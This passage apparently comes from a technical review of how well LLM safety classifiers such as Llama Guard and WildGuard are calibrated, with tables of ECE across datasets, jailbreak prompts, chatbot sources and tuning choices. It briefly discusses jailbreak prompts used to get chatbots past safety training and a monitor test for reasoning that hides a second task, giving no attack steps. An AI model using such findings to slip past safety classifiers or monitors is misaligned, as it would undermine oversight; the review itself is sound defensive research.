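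Counting texts gives the same result. Suppose the guard scores 40% of unsafe texts and 10% of safe texts at 0.80. In a dataset of 500 unsafe and 500 safe texts, 200 unsafe and 50 safe texts get this score, so 80% of the texts with this score are unsafe. In a dataset of 50 unsafe and 950 safe texts, 20 unsafe and 95 safe texts get it, so only 17% are unsafe.

| Score where 50% are unsafe | Corrected score where 5% are unsafe |
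|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 |

An operator who wants to block texts that are more likely unsafe than safe would need a threshold of 0.95 on the original scores. Temperature scaling cannot make this correction, because it never moves a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. Even an optimal classifier needs the correction. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) gives an example of one that is calibrated when two classes are equally common and loses its calibration when one class grows to 80%.

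The formula assumes that the mixture of texts within each class, safe and unsafe, is the same in the new data as in the old. It also requires scores that were calibrated on the old data, and the share of unsafe texts in the new data, which an operator may have to estimate. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) is one of several papers on estimating this share.

For guard models, the assumption about the mixture is doubtful. Many of the safe prompts in XSTest were written to resemble unsafe ones, whereas most safe prompts in ordinary traffic do not resemble them. In the counting example, suppose that only 1% of ordinary safe texts get a score of 0.80, instead of 10%. Then about 10 safe texts and 20 unsafe ones get this score, so 68% of the texts with this score are unsafe. The corrected score of 0.17 would be much too low, and the original 0.80 would be closer to the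 actual share.

The share of unsafe items can also change which of two models looks better calibrated. Hu tested general-purpose language models as moderators on a pool of items, half harmful and half harmless, and measured ECE separately for each half. Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged most of the harmless items, had an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B, which missed about half of the harmful items, had an ECE of 31% on harmful items and 6% on harmless ones.

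These figures limit the ECE at other shares of harmful items, because the ECE of a mixture cannot exceed the weighted average of its parts' ECEs. With 5% harmful items, Llama's ECE would be about 69% and OLMo's at most 8%. With 95% harmful items, Llama's would be at most 7% and OLMo's about 30%.

### A new definition of "unsafe"

The same text can have different labels in different datasets. OpenAI's moderation dataset has eight categories, which cover sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm. SimpleSafetyTests also includes prompts about scams and illegal items, so a request for help with a scam would count as unsafe under its policy but fit none of OpenAI's categories.

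Suppose a guard is calibrated with an average confidence of 95%, and a new policy reverses one label in ten, regardless of whether the guard was right. Its accuracy drops to 86% and its ECE rises to at least 9%. Knowing the new share of unsafe items does not fix this. Heiser and colleagues describe concept shift as generally hard to adapt to, because the relationship between texts and labels has changed in an unknown way. An operator needs some examples labelled under the new policy to find out what changed.

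Differences in policy can persist even after researchers reduce every dataset to two labels. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items from six datasets under one common policy. The two models' agreement with the datasets' own labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.89 and 0.87. On the 25 Aegis items it was only 0.68 and 0.61, although the models agreed with each other at 0.91. The Aegis labels may follow a different idea of "unsafe", though 25 items are too few to be sure. A guard that applied the common policy perfectly would still look overconfident on labels that follow a different one.

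Annotation rules can also differ for responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated safety judges, counts a response as harmful if the chatbot tried to comply with a harmful request, even if the instructions it gave would not work. Under a rule that requires usable help, some of the same responses would be labeled safe.

### One guard on seven sets of prompts

The table gives the ECE that Liu and colleagues measured for two guards on each set of prompts, in order of WildGuard's error.

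| Dataset | Prompts | Unsafe | WildGuard ECE (%) | Llama Guard ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 100% | 4.4 | 32.6 |
| XSTest | 450 | 44% | 5.0 | 20.5 |
| HarmBench | 239 | 100% | 6.3 | 68.1 |
| Aegis | 359 | 65% | 12.0 | 29.6 |
| WildGuardMix | 1,725 | 44% | 19.7 | 28.6 |
| ToxicChat | 2,853 | 13% | 19.8 | 11.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,680 | 31% | 33.8 | 9.0 |

Calibration error depends on how well a guard fits a dataset, not just on how hard the dataset is. WildGuard has its highest error on OpenAI's dataset, while the original Llama Guard has its lowest error there. Error can be high even on data from the collection used to tune the guard. WildGuard's developers tuned it on WildGuardMix, yet its ECE is almost 20% on that collection's test split.

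The share of unsafe prompts probably explains part of the gap between SimpleSafetyTests and OpenAI's dataset, because guards that lean towards "unsafe" do well on a set with only unsafe prompts. Liu and colleagues tried one correction that pushed WildGuard's scores strongly towards "unsafe". The guard's ECE fell to 0.2% on SimpleSafetyTests and rose to 58.7% on OpenAI's dataset.

An underconfident classifier has the opposite problem on such a set. Llama Guard classified 87 of the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests correctly, yet its ECE was 32.6%. Overconfidence alone cannot make ECE larger than the error rate, here 13%, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. At least 19 points of the ECE must therefore come from predictions that were correct more often than their confidence implied.

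WildGuard's ECE is 5.0% on XSTest and 33.8% on OpenAI's dataset, but the share of unsafe examples explains much less of this difference. By the formula for a changed share, going from 44% unsafe to 31% moves a score of 0.97 by about 2 percentage points, and no score by more than 14. The rest of the difference probably comes from the kind of text, the definition of "unsafe", or both. OpenAI's dataset consists of web text rather than chatbot prompts, and its eight categories are narrow.

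The table cannot separate these two explanations, because the datasets differ in both their definition of unsafe text and their share of it. ECE also does not show whether WildGuard flagged too much or too little. Relabelling OpenAI's texts under WildGuard's policy would isolate the effect of the definition, and resampling them to 44% unsafe would isolate the effect of the share.

The pattern seems real, since Lek and colleagues also found that WildGuard had a low ECE on XSTest (3.3%) and a high one on OpenAI's dataset (20.6%). Liu and colleagues' figure for WildGuard on OpenAI's dataset was 13 points higher, so differences in set-up also matter. In Lek and colleagues' newer study, WildGuard's error was highest (23.8%) on PHTest, where every prompt is harmless.

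### Jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt written or altered to get a chatbot past its safety training. Liu and colleagues tested the guards on 602 items from HarmBench, each with a jailbreak prompt and a chatbot's response. The table compares the results with the ECE on HarmBench's ordinary prompts for the six guards that classify both prompts and responses.

| Guard model | Ordinary prompts (%) | Jailbreak prompts (%) | Responses to jailbreaks (%) |
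|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 68.1 | 69.3 | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 30.3 | 59.6 | 24.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.8 | 46.2 | 20.8 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 50.5 | 40.4 | 21.5 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 59.4 | 54.4 | 12.1 |
| WildGuard | 6.3 | 34.9 | 13.1 |
| Average | 37.2 | 50.8 | 20.5 |

The averages come from the rows of the table. The paper prints 54.0% for jailbreak prompts, which is the average without WildGuard. Its average for responses, 20.3%, is correct and covers all nine guards.

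HarmBench's prompts are all requests for harmful output, so the share of unsafe items and the definition of "unsafe" should be much the same for ordinary prompts and jailbreaks. Comparing the two is therefore a fairly good test of how new kinds of text affect calibration error, although the two sets contain different requests. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had small errors on ordinary prompts but far larger ones on jailbreaks. Both Aegis-Guard models had very large errors on ordinary prompts and slightly smaller ones on jailbreaks.

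WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% on the jailbreak prompts even though its F1 score was 92.8%. An F1 that high means that at most 13% of its verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 13 points of the ECE, and more than 20 points must come from underconfidence. WildGuard seems to have correctly classified most of the jailbreaks as unsafe, but with much less confidence than its accuracy justified. On ordinary benchmarks, Liu and colleagues found that it was overconfident instead.

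Jailbreak prompts are often long, so Liu and colleagues checked whether length could explain the errors. They divided the prompts into three groups by length and tested the three generations of Llama Guard on each group.

| Guard model | Length under 200 (%) | 200 to 499 (%) | 500 or more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 68.4 | 76.5 | 66.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 60.9 | 61.9 | 50.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 49.6 | 46.7 | 33.4 |

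All three guards had their lowest error on the longest prompts, so length is unlikely to be the cause. Liu and colleagues conclude that the jailbreak wording itself makes the guards unreliable. That is plausible, but this check rules out only prompt length as an alternative explanation.

All six guards were better calibrated on the responses than on the jailbreak prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks change the style of the prompt more than that of the response. The share of unsafe items may also contribute. All the prompts are harmful, but some of the responses are harmless, such as refusals. A guard that leans towards "safe" will do badly on a set with only harmful items, whatever their style.

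### A new source of responses

Chatbots differ in how they phrase answers and how often they refuse. Liu and colleagues divided the HarmBench responses by the chatbot that wrote them and kept ten groups. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9.2% on responses from Qwen to 37.3% on those from Koala, an older open chatbot. The other guards varied widely too; Llama Guard 2, for instance, ranged from 5.8% to 39.4%.

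Each group has only 33 to 69 responses, and ECE tends to be too high in small samples. Chance makes the accuracy in each bin too high or too low, and both add to ECE because it uses the absolute difference between accuracy and confidence. For 60 predictions from a perfectly calibrated guard, ECE will be about 2% on average if every confidence is near 97%, but about 12% if the predictions are spread evenly over eight bins.

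WildGuard's average over the ten groups is 19.8%, compared with 13.1% on the full set. The difference between Qwen and Koala is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but most of the smaller differences between chatbots mean little.

Liu and colleagues suspect that guards generalise poorly when their developers tune them on responses from a single chatbot. The averages fit this suspicion. The HarmBench classifiers and WildGuard, whose tuning data came from more varied chatbots, have average calibration errors of 19% to 20% over the ten groups, compared with 25% to 32% for the Llama Guard and Aegis-Guard models. But WildGuard's error varies more from chatbot to chatbot than that of Aegis-Guard Defensive, which ranges from 22% to 41%, so varied tuning data may lower the error without making it more consistent.

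The share of unsafe responses can also depend on which chatbot is responding. In another test with the same jailbreaks, all nine guards had an ECE of 0.0% on GPT-4's responses. Liu and colleagues explain that the jailbreaks mostly failed and GPT-4 refused clearly, which made its responses easy to classify. This result is therefore little evidence of how the guards would handle a harmful answer from GPT-4.

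*A Coin Flip for Safety* measured accuracy instead of calibration and found similar variation. It compared four automated judges, including Llama Guard 3 and an Aegis-Guard model, with human labels on responses from four chatbots. On unaltered harmful requests, one HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Accuracy also varied with the category of harm.

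These figures are lower than one would expect in ordinary use because the human labellers saw only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, which excluded most of the easy refusals. Still, a judge that is 90% confident but right only half the time would have an ECE of about 40%.

### The prompt's influence on response verdicts

The prompt should sometimes affect the verdict on a response. For example, a response that merely agrees with the user can be safe or unsafe depending on what the user proposed. But a blank response is harmless after any prompt, and when Liu and colleagues tested blank responses, all three generations of Llama Guard assigned "safe" a much lower probability after unsafe prompts than after safe ones.

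Lek and colleagues found the same problem with real text. They took 250 safe responses and paired each one with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe prompt. The unsafe prompt raised the average probability of "unsafe" by 39 points for Qwen3Guard, 29 for WildGuard and 21 for Llama Guard 3. It made almost no difference to ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate templates for prompts and responses.

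This influence can make calibration depend on how often a chatbot refuses. In a dataset where harmful prompts usually get harmful answers, a guard can score responses well by judging the prompt. If the same guard then checks a chatbot that refuses most harmful requests, many of the safe responses will follow harmful prompts, and their "unsafe" scores will be too high. The formula that corrects for a changed share of unsafe items would not fix this, because the mix of safe items has also changed.

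Two of the HarmBench tests nearly isolate the prompt's effect on calibration. Liu and colleagues measured ECE twice on almost the same set of responses, once with the original harmful requests as prompts and once with the jailbreak versions. The average ECE over nine guards barely changed, from 19.8% to 20.3%, but Llama Guard 3 improved from 27.2% to 20.8% and the larger HarmBench classifier worsened from 15.1% to 27.1%.

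## Tuning the classifier on in-domain or general data

Developers who want to lower a guard model's calibration error in one domain can tune it further, either on labelled examples from that domain or on a broad mixture of safety data. No published study seems to have fully compared how the two choices affect calibration. The closest one tuned general-purpose models on in-domain prompts and had no group tuned on general data. The remaining evidence comes from published guards, which differ in more than their tuning data, and from studies of data choice that measured accuracy or ranking rather than calibration.

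### The comparison that would settle the question

The experiment would use four copies of one base model. All the tuned copies would get the same number of labelled examples and the same training settings.

| Copy | Tuning data |
|---|---|
| Untuned | None |
| In-domain | 4,000 examples from the target domain |
| General | 4,000 examples from a broad safety mixture |
| Mixed | 2,000 examples of each kind |

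The experimenters would test every copy on new texts from the target domain and on texts from outside it, before and after temperature scaling. This would give 16 ECE values.

The datasets being compared should contain the same number of examples, because a larger one could produce better results through size alone. In practice, in-domain examples are scarce and general ones plentiful, so a developer may have to choose between 500 in-domain examples and 40,000 general ones. Comparing those is also useful, but it mixes the effect of domain with the effect of quantity. The share of unsafe examples should also be the same in every dataset, since it affects how likely the classifier is to answer "unsafe".

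Temperature scaling can distinguish between two possible benefits of in-domain data. If the in-domain copy's advantage disappears once each copy has its own fitted temperature, the data only changed overall confidence, which a small calibration set could have done with fewer resources. If the advantage remains, tuning changed something that one temperature cannot, such as a bias towards one label. Question-answering research suggests temperature scaling would not remove every difference. *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) found that it lowered ECE both in and out of domain, but ECE stayed higher out of domain.

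A fair in-domain test also needs texts from the same domain that were collected separately from the tuning data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers of malicious prompts on examples from the same datasets as the training examples, and also on datasets held out entirely from training. AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, was 8 to 16.5 points lower on the held-out datasets. Part of a classifier's apparent skill in a domain can therefore be familiarity with how one dataset is worded and labelled.

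Testing a tuned model's calibration on both matching and non-matching datasets is routine. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020) measured ECE this way, but it used the non-matching datasets only for testing. This design also needs a second model tuned on the other data. *FlexGuard* (2026), which trains a guard to give a continuous risk score, lists among its limitations that it did not systematically test how other data sources would affect the calibration of that score.

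### Tuning on 500 in-domain prompts

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) compared untuned models with models tuned on in-domain data. They asked three sizes of Qwen3, a general-purpose language model, to label prompts safe or unsafe, and used the probability of the verdict token as the confidence. They then tuned each model on 500 random prompts from OpenAI's moderation dataset. They used the rest of that dataset as the in-domain test and XSTest as the out-of-domain test. They calculated ECE using bins with equal numbers of predictions, so their figures are not exactly comparable with those of Liu and colleagues.

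| Model | OpenAI, untuned (%) | OpenAI, tuned (%) | XSTest, untuned (%) | XSTest, tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.2 | 3.5 | 23.0 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.3 | 5.3 | 18.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.3 | 3.9 | 15.5 | 6.8 |

Tuning reduced calibration error on both datasets, and more so on the one from the same domain as the tuning data. ECE fell by an average of 15.0 points on OpenAI's dataset and 9.9 points on XSTest.

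The smallest model's calibration improved mainly because it became less confident. Before tuning, it classified 82.2% of OpenAI's prompts correctly, and its ECE of 16.2% implies a mean confidence of about 98%. After tuning, its accuracy was 83.7% and its ECE 3.5%, so its mean confidence was at most about 87%. On XSTest, its accuracy rose by only one point, while its mean confidence fell from about 98% to 88% or less. Much of the 4-billion-parameter model's improvement on OpenAI's dataset came from higher accuracy, which rose from 74.1% to 87.5%.

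Tuning on 500 of OpenAI's prompts roughly halved the error on XSTest, even though those prompts are out-of-domain for XSTest. Some of the improvement on OpenAI's own prompts may therefore have come from tuning on labelled safety examples of any kind. To tell how much of the 15-point improvement came from matching the domain, we would need a model tuned on 500 prompts from a general mixture.

The same study also tuned the models on multiple-choice commonsense questions, and their calibration error was lower out of domain than in domain. After tuning on CommonsenseQA, the models had an ECE of 6.0% to 8.8% on that dataset and 4.3% to 4.8% on OpenBookQA, where they were more accurate. Tuning on in-domain data therefore does not guarantee the lowest calibration error if the in-domain test is harder.

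The untuned Qwen3 models also had much room to improve, since they gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 100%. A guard that has already learned from safety labels may gain less. When Pham and colleagues tuned a guard further, its average ECE on eight standard benchmarks barely changed.

### Why tuning changes confidence

Developers usually tune a classifier by minimising cross-entropy, which is the negative log-likelihood averaged over the tuning examples. Suppose a model cannot tell the texts in some group apart and gives them all the same score s for "unsafe". If 70% of them are unsafe, the average loss is

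$$L(s) = -0.7 \ln s - 0.3 \ln(1 - s)$$

| Score s | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

The loss is lowest at s = 0.70, which is the calibrated score. A model that is 99% confident about such texts has a high loss, so tuning will lower its confidence. Given enough examples from the right distribution, minimising cross-entropy therefore tends to improve calibration on it. Yaldiz and colleagues explain their results this way.

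The argument no longer holds when the model is tuned for a long time on few examples, because it can memorise each example's label. It then stops grouping together texts of which 70% are unsafe, and the loss keeps falling as its confidence rises. Guo and colleagues explained overconfidence in image classifiers this way.

Suppose a safety classifier correctly labels all its tuning examples and 90% of new texts, and the gap between its two logits is the same size for every text. Further tuning doubles the gap from 2 to 4 without changing any predicted label.

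| Logit gap | Confidence | Loss on tuning examples | Loss on new texts | ECE on new texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.13 | 0.33 | 1.9% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.02 | 0.42 | 8.2% |

Judged by the tuning examples, the guard has improved. On new texts its accuracy is the same and its probabilities are worse.

Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026) observed this in practice in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*. They tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion on five text classification tasks, such as the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of bank customers' questions. For the review task, they used 32 to 512 examples. They judged the probabilities by cross-entropy on new texts because they consider ECE a poor measure of overall quality. Tuning until the loss on the training examples stopped falling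 gave the best labels but overconfident probabilities. Stopping earlier gave better probabilities and slightly worse labels. The fully tuned models looked perfectly calibrated on the tuning examples, so a developer who checks calibration only on those examples will not notice the overconfidence.

These results agree with those of Yaldiz and colleagues, who found that tuning on 500 examples improved calibration. In both studies, the tuned models generally gave much better probabilities than the untuned ones. Estienne and colleagues also found that long tuning does not achieve all of the possible improvement. After tuning, the best correction was simply to rescale confidence, whereas untuned models also needed a shift towards some labels and away from others. In-domain tuning seems to have taught the models how common each label was, leaving overconfidence as the main fault. *Bayesian-LoRA*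 (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes miscalibration as a common result of tuning on small datasets.

A tuned model can be highly confident and still well calibrated. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Updating all the weights gave a mean confidence of 96% and an ECE of only 1.8%. Updating only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, gave a mean confidence of 76% to 80% and an ECE of about 15%. With the smaller LoRA setting, ECE was 29% on examples where annotators disagreed about the label and 5.5% on clear ones. A safety classifier could show a similar gap, because content moderation has many disputed cases, but this experiment covers a different task and a single training run.

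The tuning loss does not directly limit a classifier's confidence outside the tuning domain. For example, a classifier might learn from its tuning data that 95% of prompts about buying ammunition are unsafe. If an operator uses it on a hunting forum, where only 5% of such prompts are unsafe, it may still give them a 95% probability of being unsafe. Calibration can get worse even if confidence stays the same or falls, as long as accuracy falls more.

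*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports figures for Llama-3.1-8B tuned on science questions from OpenBookQA with a method designed to limit overconfidence.

| Test set | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (in-domain) | 86.9 | 6.5 |
| ARC, easy questions | 85.5 | 5.6 |
| ARC, hard questions | 81.6 | 7.1 |
| Chemistry | 45.6 | 26.5 |
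| Physics | 40.4 | 30.3 |

The ARC questions are close to the tuning data, and the model is about as well calibrated on them as it is in domain. On physics, accuracy is 47 points lower than in domain. If the ECE on physics is mostly overconfidence, mean confidence is about 71%, at most 23 points lower than in domain. The model became less confident on unfamiliar questions, but not nearly enough to match the drop in accuracy.

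### From Llama Guard to Aegis-Guard

The best natural comparison among published guards comes from the nine models that Liu and colleagues tested. NVIDIA made both Aegis-Guard models by tuning the original Llama Guard on NVIDIA's own Aegis dataset, so the three models share an architecture and a starting point. The dataset consists of human-labelled conversations, with prompts from the existing HH-RLHF collection and responses from a Mistral model.

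The two versions differ in how they treat texts that annotators marked "Needs Caution" because they were unsure about them. The Defensive version counts these texts as unsafe, and the Permissive version counts them as safe.

The table gives the ECE of all three guards, in order of the share of unsafe items in each dataset.

| Dataset | Unsafe | Llama Guard (%) | Aegis Defensive (%) | Aegis Permissive (%) |
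|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat prompts | 13% | 11.0 | 20.5 | 8.2 |
| WildGuardMix responses | 17% | 14.2 | 29.3 | 15.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation prompts | 31% | 9.0 | 30.2 | 15.7 |
| WildGuardMix prompts | 44% | 28.6 | 8.0 | 12.6 |
| XSTest prompts | 44% | 20.5 | 23.5 | 18.6 |
| HarmBench responses | 45% | 23.2 | 26.1 | 18.0 |
| SafeRLHF responses | 50% | 24.4 | 30.9 | 25.6 |
| BeaverTails responses | 55% | 29.1 | 18.1 | 18.6 |
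| Aegis prompts | 65% | 29.6 | 16.4 | 22.6 |
| SimpleSafetyTests prompts | 100% | 32.6 | 9.7 | 16.5 |
| HarmBench prompts | 100% | 68.1 | 50.5 | 59.4 |

On the in-domain test, the Aegis prompts, ECE fell by 13 points for the Defensive version and 7 points for the Permissive one. It fell more on WildGuardMix prompts, which come from another source, by 21 and 16 points, so the improvement on Aegis may not be due to in-domain tuning. On OpenAI's dataset, ECE rose for both versions and more than tripled for the Defensive one.

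Similarity to the Aegis data does not explain which datasets improved. BeaverTails and SafeRLHF share their prompts, which, like the Aegis prompts, come partly from HH-RLHF. Yet the Defensive version's error fell by 11 points on BeaverTails and rose by 6.5 points on SafeRLHF.

The share of unsafe items better predicts how the error changes. The Defensive version's error fell on all four datasets that are more than half unsafe and rose on six of the seven others. This would be expected if the extra tuning mainly made the guard more likely to answer "unsafe". WildGuardMix prompts are the exception, probably because Llama Guard missed 61% of the unsafe prompts there, which left much room for improvement from flagging more.

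Liu and colleagues also tested the guards on a prompt of a single space, which gives a rough idea of each guard's default. Llama Guard gave "safe" a probability of 76%, Aegis-Guard Permissive 53% and Aegis-Guard Defensive 29%. Both Aegis-Guard models had therefore moved towards "unsafe" even on a prompt with no content.

The decision about "Needs Caution" changed calibration about as much as the extra tuning did. The two versions' ECE differs by 6 points on the Aegis prompts, 12 on ToxicChat and more than 14 on OpenAI's dataset. The Permissive version was more consistent, with a lower ECE than Llama Guard on eight of the 11 datasets and an increase of no more than 7 points on any of the others. A developer who collects in-domain data could lose most of the benefit by labeling borderline cases in a way that does not suit how the guard will be used.

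This comparison shows what happened when a company tuned a guard on one more dataset. It cannot show that in-domain data did better than general data would have, because nobody tuned Llama Guard on an equal number of general examples. It does give some evidence that further tuning doesn't always make a guard more confident, since Liu and colleagues list Llama Guard, but neither Aegis-Guard model, as overconfident.

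### Error on a guard's own dataset and on others

If tuning on matching data were enough for good calibration, each guard would have its lowest ECE on test data from the collection used to tune it. The table uses figures from Liu and colleagues to compare each guard's ECE on that collection with its ECE on the other datasets for the same task.

| Guard and task | Own dataset (%) | Average of others (%) | Range of others (%) |
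|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, prompts | 19.7 | 13.6 | 4.4–33.8 |
| WildGuard, responses | 15.9 | 19.8 | 12.8–23.3 |
| Aegis Defensive, prompts | 16.4 | 23.7 | 8.0–50.5 |
| Aegis Permissive, prompts | 22.6 | 21.8 | 8.2–59.4 |
| HarmBench-Llama, responses | 15.1 | 32.3 | 19.4–52.5 |
| HarmBench-Mistral, responses | 13.1 | 19.4 | 14.5–25.6 |

Only the two HarmBench classifiers have their lowest calibration error on their own dataset. Of the others, WildGuard is the clearest example, with an error on its own test prompts almost four times its error on XSTest (5.0%). Its error is also lower on four of the six other prompt sets. The WildGuardMix test set contains many adversarial prompts, whereas XSTest consists of short prompts with a clear answer, so WildGuard probably makes more mistakes on its own test set while remaining about as confident.

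The HarmBench results are weaker evidence for in-domain data than they look, because the responses come from the validation set that HarmBench's developers used while tuning their Llama classifier. Developers use a validation set to choose between versions of a model, so results on it tend to be better than on new data from the same domain.

The task also changes between the datasets. The HarmBench classifiers are meant to check whether an attack on a chatbot succeeded, meaning that the response does the harmful thing the prompt asked for. Most WildGuardMix responses are safe, and many answer ordinary questions. A classifier that looks for compliance with the request may flag a helpful answer to a harmless question. That could explain HarmBench-Llama's ECE of 52.5% on WildGuardMix responses. Since the classifier tends to be overconfident, an ECE that high suggests it misjudged more than half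 of these responses. A guard that labelled all of them safe would have been wrong about only 17%.

The HarmBench gap therefore reflects a change of task and definition as well as domain. It still suggests that a narrowly tuned classifier may be unreliable as a general filter.

Comparing broad tuning mixtures with narrower ones across published guards is also difficult. In tests by Lek and colleagues, LLaDA-Guard had a lower average ECE than Qwen3Guard despite being tuned on far fewer examples, but the two also differ in base model and scoring method.

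### Data choice and classification performance

Research on specialised domains has mostly measured whether a guard catches more harmful texts. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that guards need to improve in some fields. It tested 19 guards on texts based on the safety rules of eight fields. WildGuard's F1 score was 86.5 in finance and 55.0 in code generation. Llama Guard 4 scored 83.5 on cybersecurity but 5.3 on rules from the EU's AI Act. Kang and colleagues did not use measures based on probabilities, partly because they saw no clear evidence that token probabilities from guards are calibrated. Their results therefore do not show how calibration varies between fields.

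In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a guard for finance, medicine and law. One of their examples is a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk. The request is therefore about misleading investors, but a general guard may classify it as safe.

ExpGuard's training set combines 19,907 examples from the three fields with 36,746 general ones. GPT-4o wrote the harmful prompts for the specialised part around 2,646 technical terms collected from Wikipedia. On a test set checked by experts, ExpGuard beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses, and it was competitive on eight public benchmarks. The two classifiers differ in more than their tuning data, so the specialised examples may not explain the whole gap. The results suggest that developers can add specialised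 data without losing general classification performance, but they don't measure calibration.

The filtering of the ExpGuard data could affect calibration. Choi and colleagues had three language models label every example, and kept an example only if at least two gave it the same category of harm or labelled it harmless. This removed the ambiguous examples, which made up 4.8% of the specialised data. Filtering makes the labels cleaner, but the guard is then trained on fewer of the borderline cases from which it could learn to be less confident. Tuning a second copy on the unfiltered data would be an easy way to test whether this makes the guard overconfident on borderline texts.

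*How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) provides more controlled evidence on data choice. Martin and Roger tuned Qwen3 models to answer a yes-or-no question about a text with a single token, then tested them on questions and texts from other domains. Their main measure was AUC, which depends only on ranking.

Tuning on a related domain brought most of the benefit of in-domain tuning. In the main test, the models had to spot dangerous actions in records of AI agents at work. A model tuned only on conversations in which users seek help with cyberattacks improved 75% as much as a model tuned on agent records. Tuning on conversations about chemical weapons or on film reviews, which are less similar to the test, helped less.

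Martin and Roger also ran a version of the mixed group in which they kept a limited set of agent records and added more and more of the cyberattack conversations. The ranking of agent records was still improving when the added data outnumbered the in-domain data by 14 to 1. A developer with few in-domain examples should therefore probably add related data instead of tuning on those alone. Related data might also reduce the overconfidence that comes from memorising a small dataset, but this experiment did not measure that.

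Martin and Roger found that tuning on film reviews helped a surprising amount in a test of whether a model's reasoning hides a second task. They attribute this partly to the untuned model's extremely poor calibration on that test. If they are right, even labels from an unrelated domain can repair some faults in a model's scores.

None of these studies can replace the missing comparison. *Baszta* comes a little closer because its style-matched tuning data and fitted temperatures together closed the classifier's gap on out-of-domain texts, but it measured that gap in F1, which is not a calibration metric.

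### Adding ordinary instruction data

Ordinary instruction data has no safety labels, but tuning on it can affect whether a safety classifier follows its instructions. This matters for classifiers that receive the policy as part of the input, because operators expect to change the policy without retuning.

Martin and Roger found two ways in which tuning on a single task can make a model ignore its instructions. They call the first overflowing. After they tuned a model to detect cyberattacks, it also gave higher scores to texts about chemical harm and misinformation, even though the question was still only about cyberattacks. In the second, called sticking, they tuned a model to detect harm and then asked it whether the user in similar texts was French. The tuned model still answered "yes" to harmful texts, while the untuned model had answered correctly.

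Both failures appear in the distribution of scores as well as in the labels. Martin and Roger plotted the log-odds of "yes", which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "no", and found that tuning raised these scores for texts where the correct answer was "no". A guard with this fault would confidently apply a policy that its operator had already replaced, and temperature scaling could not correct its verdicts.

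Further tuning on ordinary instructions largely removed both faults and only slightly reduced performance on the original task. When 3,000 classification examples were shuffled together with 200,000 instruction examples, the classification examples had almost no weight in the loss, because each contributed a single token while the instruction examples averaged about 4,000 tokens. Training on all the classification examples first and the instructions afterwards gave results comparable to classification training alone, for models of 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. Giving the classification examples more weight in the loss also helped.

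Tuning a finished guard on ordinary instructions can instead make it worse. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala et al., 2026) tuned Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and a small Granite Guardian on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with answers. All three guards got worse at responding to harmful prompts, to different degrees, and Granite Guardian declined most. The test was crude because it used only 20 harmful prompts and searched the outputs for refusal keywords, although guards do not normally produce refusals. The paper did not measure ECE.

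The source of the training answers may explain why this result differs from Martin and Roger's. Martin and Roger trained each model on its own answers to the instructions, so that training would not teach it a new style. Alpaca's answers came from a different model, and a guard that learns their style may no longer begin its output with a verdict. An evaluator could still renormalise the probabilities over the two label words, but the resulting score might mean little.

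Hu compared four guards with six general-purpose models on the same items. The general-purpose models had been tuned on instruction data, with no dedicated safety tuning. Their ECEs ranged from 12.6% to 36.8%, compared with 7.6% to 17.8% for the guards. Tuning on safety labels probably helped lower the guards' errors, though some of the items come from collections that the guards' developers had used for tuning.

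Hu also found that calibration improved substantially without dedicated safety tuning. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 36.8% and wrongly flagged 85% of harmless items, compared with 10.9% and 17% for a version tuned on a stronger model's written-out reasoning. Hu let the tuned version reason before giving a verdict, so the improvement may come from the reasoning at test time as much as from the tuning data.

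## Temperature scaling and the data used to fit it

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues made popular in 2017, is the usual way to correct a trained classifier's confidence. The labelled texts used to fit the temperature can be in-domain or general. There is no direct comparison of the two for tuning, but Liu and colleagues made one for temperature scaling by fitting temperatures for three guard models on each kind of data.

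### Fitting a temperature

Temperature scaling takes four steps:

1. Collect labelled texts that played no part in tuning the guard.
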